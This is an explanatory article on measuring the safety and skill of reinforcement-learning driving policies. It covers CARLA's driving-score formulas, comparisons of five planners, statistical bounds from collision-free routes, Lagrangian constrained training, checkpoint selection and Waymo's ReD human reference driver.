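Evaluators often measure near misses by time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. This measure misses some close passes. A car that overtakes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare may never be on a collision course, so evaluators should also record the smallest sideways gap.

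Comfort also needs its own measure. Jaeger and colleagues compared two ways of generating steering and pedal commands, one of which ruled out distributions that favour extremes such as full throttle or full braking. Both versions had a driving score of 41 and completed 94% of their routes, but these metrics could not show whether one was more comfortable.

Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL in the same towns that the benchmark uses for testing, which the rules allow. They have not tested it in new towns, so its scores are evidence of skill only in familiar towns.

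Some researchers have proposed measures of driving skill that don't depend on finishing a route. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* assesses how well a car stays in the centre of its lane, avoids weaving, keeps to the speed limit and avoids collisions. These measures are meant to compare how serious different failures are, which a plain success rate can't do.

### CARLA's driving score

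CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* combines completion and infractions into one number for each route:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

R is the percentage of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of type j, and p is the factor for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps R but replaces the product with a fraction, in which each infraction has a coefficient c:

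$$DS = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor p in version 2.0 | Coefficient c in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose a car covers 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Version 2.0 gives 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. Version 2.1 gives 80/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1 for the same drive, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

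The older weights would fail a simple preference test because a car that hits a pedestrian scores slightly higher than one that runs two red lights. Hitting the pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, while running the two lights multiplies it by 0.49. Version 2.1 reverses this order by raising the multiplier for two red lights to 0.56 and keeping the one for hitting a pedestrian at 0.50.

Under the older formula, participants also learned to raise their scores by ending routes early, as the CARLA organisers explained when they announced version 2.1 for March 2025. The next table shows why this worked for a car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of its route.

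| Where the car stops | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the route | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under version 2.0, this car does best by stopping after two collisions. Under version 2.1, it always gains by continuing, though less each time.

The overall driving score is the average over all routes and depends heavily on how many hazards each route contains. The privileged planner Think2Drive reportedly handled 84% of hazards. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a car with that success rate on routes with 90 hazards, multiplying the score by 0.65 for each failure. The car averaged 14 infractions per route and a driving score of 0.6 out of 100. By the same arithmetic, it would score about 56 on routes with ten hazards.

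### Five planners on the same routes

Jaeger and colleagues compared five planners with privileged input under version 2.0. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, PlanT learned by imitating PDM-Lite, and the other three learned from reward. The last three columns are infraction rates per kilometre, following CARLA's convention.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Pedestrians hit | Vehicle collisions | Minimum-speed violations |
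|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| CaRL | 64 | 82 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| PlanT | 62 | 96 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 3.18 |
| Roach | 22 | 77 | 0.45 | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| Think2Drive | 7 | 39 | 0.97 | 2.55 | 18.05 |

Roach and CaRL look almost equal when compared only by the share of their routes they completed, but Roach hit vehicles nearly seven times as often as CaRL and pedestrians 45 times as often.

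The driving score separates Roach from CaRL but doesn't show how CaRL and PlanT differ. Their scores are only two points apart, although PlanT completed much more of its routes and CaRL hit fewer pedestrians. Someone choosing between them would need to know whether points were lost for missing an exit or for injuring a pedestrian.

PDM-Lite had the highest score and the fewest collisions, but it averaged 12.5 km/h, against 16.4 for CaRL, and had 4.5 times as many violations for driving much slower than nearby traffic, which CARLA penalises. Slow driving may have helped it avoid collisions. It was also the only planner in the table that received the type of each upcoming staged hazard from CARLA, and it had special rules for some types. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that a planner with hand-written rules would drive better in situations nobody had prepared for.

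Even CaRL's collision rate is high by human standards. It collided with another vehicle 0.36 times per kilometre, or about once every 2.8 km, though on routes with many staged hazards.

### How many clean routes establish safety

The benchmark has 36 routes. Suppose a policy completes n independent routes without a collision. If its true collision rate per route were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

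$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Routes without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% per route |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that completes the whole benchmark without a collision could therefore still crash on about one route in 12 or 13. A single collision in 36 routes raises the upper bound on its crash rate to about 12.5%.

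The bound holds only if the test routes are independent. Jaeger and colleagues ran each trained policy three times on each of 36 routes, which reduces the noise in the scores, but those 108 drives give less information than drives on 108 different routes would. The bound also applies only to routes like those in the test.

Human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less often, engineers would need about 2.5 million km of driving without a crash, which would take 17 years of non-stop driving at CaRL's average speed. A fast simulator can cover that distance, but the result then depends on how realistic its traffic is.

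If one policy crashes on 2% of routes and another on 1%, engineers need to test each on about 2,300 routes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Limiting safety cost during training

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a separate number, the cost. The cost might be 1 for each collision or for each step spent too close to another car. As *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) sets out, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

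$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method, called Lagrangian, turns the limit into a price λ:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here α sets how fast λ changes. If the cost function counts collisions, λ acts as a crash penalty that grows until the policy crashes rarely enough. This automates the growing penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested and lets designers choose an acceptable crash rate directly.

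The multiplier λ can overshoot because it keeps rising as long as the collision rate is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode and the step size α is 1. While the policy collides in 15% of episodes, λ rises by 0.10 per update. Even if the policy then stops colliding, λ falls by only 0.05 per update, since the collision rate can't go below zero. The policy may drive too cautiously for a while, drive less safely as λ falls, and then repeat the cycle.

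A realistic crash limit is also hard to enforce this way. One of CaRL's training batches covers at most 39 km. With a limit of one crash per 500,000 km, nearly every batch would contain no crashes, so the penalty on crashes would not increase, even if the policy crashed ten times too often. A batch with one crash would show a crash rate almost 13,000 times the limit. A limit on near misses would be more practical.

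The limit normally applies to the average over whole drives, so a policy that drives perfectly on motorways could meet it while driving dangerously near schools. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two alternatives. One lets the penalty weight vary with the situation, so that it can be higher near a school. The other adds a safety layer that replaces an action with the nearest one considered safe according to a learned estimate of the cost.

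#### What the cost curve reveals

Plotting safety violations, such as collisions, beside return lets engineers distinguish runs with identical reward curves. If return stays at 80 while collisions fall from ten per hundred episodes to two, further training is making the car safer. An earlier checkpoint is probably better if collisions rise instead.

The simulated driving experiments in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show why curves for both safety and skill are necessary. TIRL-PPO, one of several methods compared, survived for 9,460 steps by barely moving. PPO-Shielding reached high speeds but crashed after 93 steps, with about 7% of the route completed. Plotting only survival or only speed would make one of these methods look excellent.

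The paper's own method adds costs for breaking rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order. With a strict cost limit of 0.02, its collision rate was 0.143, the lowest in the comparison and 45% below that of standard PPO. The limit applied to rule-breaking, so it did not cap the collision rate at 2%.

*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) plotted how closely vehicles followed their planned paths separately from the share of time they were unsafe. Both curves oscillated under two Lagrangian methods. When the Lagrange multiplier in one of these methods started between 4 and 6, tracking got worse and safety did not improve significantly. With only a single reward curve, readers could have mistaken the poorer tracking for a trade-off that made driving safer. The experiment used only one seed, so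 the size of the effect is uncertain.

The average cost can also hide these oscillations. If the cost alternates between 0 and 0.10, its average of 0.05 meets a limit of 0.05, but the policy exceeds that limit half the time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) therefore reports the average cost, how often the cost exceeded the limit, and by how much.

### Choosing a checkpoint

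The checkpoint with the highest return may not be the safest. The table gives two invented checkpoints trained on CaRL's reward. Every collision happens halfway along the route and incurs an extra one-point penalty.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a route without a collision | 90 | 86 |
| Routes with a collision | 4% | 1% |
| Average return | 88.2 | 85.6 |

An engineer choosing by return would pick A, which crashes four times as often as B. B has the lower return because it loses more points for small faults, such as drifting from the centre of its lane, which occur on every route, while crashes occur on only a few.

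A similar choice arose with CaRL's wider overhead view, which is privileged input. In Jaeger and colleagues' short runs, the wider view cut vehicle collisions from 1.41 to 0.91 per kilometre but lowered the driving score, so choosing by score would have favoured the design that collided more. This comparison was between two designs, though, rather than two checkpoints of one run.

In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, further training on the proxy lowered the true reward. This is more direct evidence than we have from driving that the best checkpoint can come before the end of training. Gran Turismo Sophy's designers avoided this risk because they did not use return to choose their checkpoint.

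When the test is small, a checkpoint chosen for its safety record may owe that record to chance. Suppose ten checkpoints all crash on 5% of routes, and engineers test each on 36 routes. Each checkpoint has a 16% chance of finishing without a crash. If the results are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. Engineers should test the chosen checkpoint again on routes that played no part in the choice. They can also set a maximum collision rate first and compare returns only among the checkpoints that meet it.

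### A reference driver

Recorded human driving is a limited standard for skill because a recording can't react to other cars. In Jaeger and colleagues' nuPlan tests, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 93.5 when the other cars also repeated their recordings. When the other cars followed a reactive rule instead, the same paths scored 80.3, below CaRL's 90.6. The score fell because the human drivers' cars were repeating manoeuvres in traffic that no longer matched the recording.

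In June 2026, the self-driving car operator Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a simulated human driver that can react to events. Waymo developed ReD with TU Delft, a Dutch university, and uses it as a benchmark for how well its own system avoids crashes. It has released research code under a non-commercial licence. The underlying paper is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026).

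Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to make what they observe match what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver works in four steps:

1. It estimates another vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is changing, so it can miss slow changes far away.
2. It predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, favouring paths that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks one.
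3. It adds up surprise, a measure of how badly its current plan now fits its preferences, such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and not braking harshly.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it chooses a new plan from a limited number of candidates.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three conflicts: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that turns right on red without giving way. They tuned the model's settings by hand using only the first two. In the third, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's.

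The model also crashes where people tend to crash. When the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator hit it, and the model hit it in 82% of runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans cut the model's crash rate to 52%.

This makes the model useful for interpreting collisions, which a plain count does not distinguish. A policy that crashes where the reference driver usually escapes has a clear weakness. If the reference driver usually crashes too, the collision may have been very hard to avoid, and a policy that avoids it has outperformed that driver.

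Reacting faster than a person isn't always safer. When Schumann and colleagues removed the gradual build-up of surprise from the model, it responded sooner and avoided every crash in the turning conflict. But when the oncoming car crossed only partly into the lane, this version braked to a stop in that car's path and usually crashed.

The published tests cover only a small part of driving skill. Each involved one other vehicle, which didn't react, and the data for the detailed comparisons came from simulator studies in Britain and Canada. The paper compared the model with people and did not assess an automated vehicle. The tests mainly show that ReD, which Waymo calls careful and competent, resembles the people in those studies, many of whom crashed. The paper's preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that four of the seven authors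 worked for Waymo and that Waymo funded part of the university's research. Independent groups can use the released code to check the results.

### From simulation to real roads

There is little evidence that higher return in simulation leads to safer driving on real roads. Jaeger and colleagues left the transfer of CaRL to real cars for future work. Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km between incidents was measured in simulation. Kendall and colleagues' camera-driven car learned on a real road, so its success isn't evidence of transfer from simulation.

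In a more direct test, Osiński and colleagues tried camera-driven policies on a real car, and simulator scores poorly predicted performance on the road, even among the policies that drove reasonably well. However, each type of policy had only about 40 drives, and even 40 drives without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of 7%.

*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* offers some evidence that training curves are linked to later behaviour. The Lagrangian policies whose curves oscillated in training were also unstable in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which usually combine a real vehicle with simulated traffic. These tests include real steering and braking but not the full variety of conditions on a public road.

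None of these studies showed that raising a policy's return in simulation reduced collisions on public roads. To test this directly, researchers would drive several checkpoints from one training run over the same real routes and compare their rankings by return and by safety. Collisions would be too rare to rank the checkpoints by safety, so the researchers would have to count safety-driver interventions and near misses over enough kilometres to tell the checkpoints apart.
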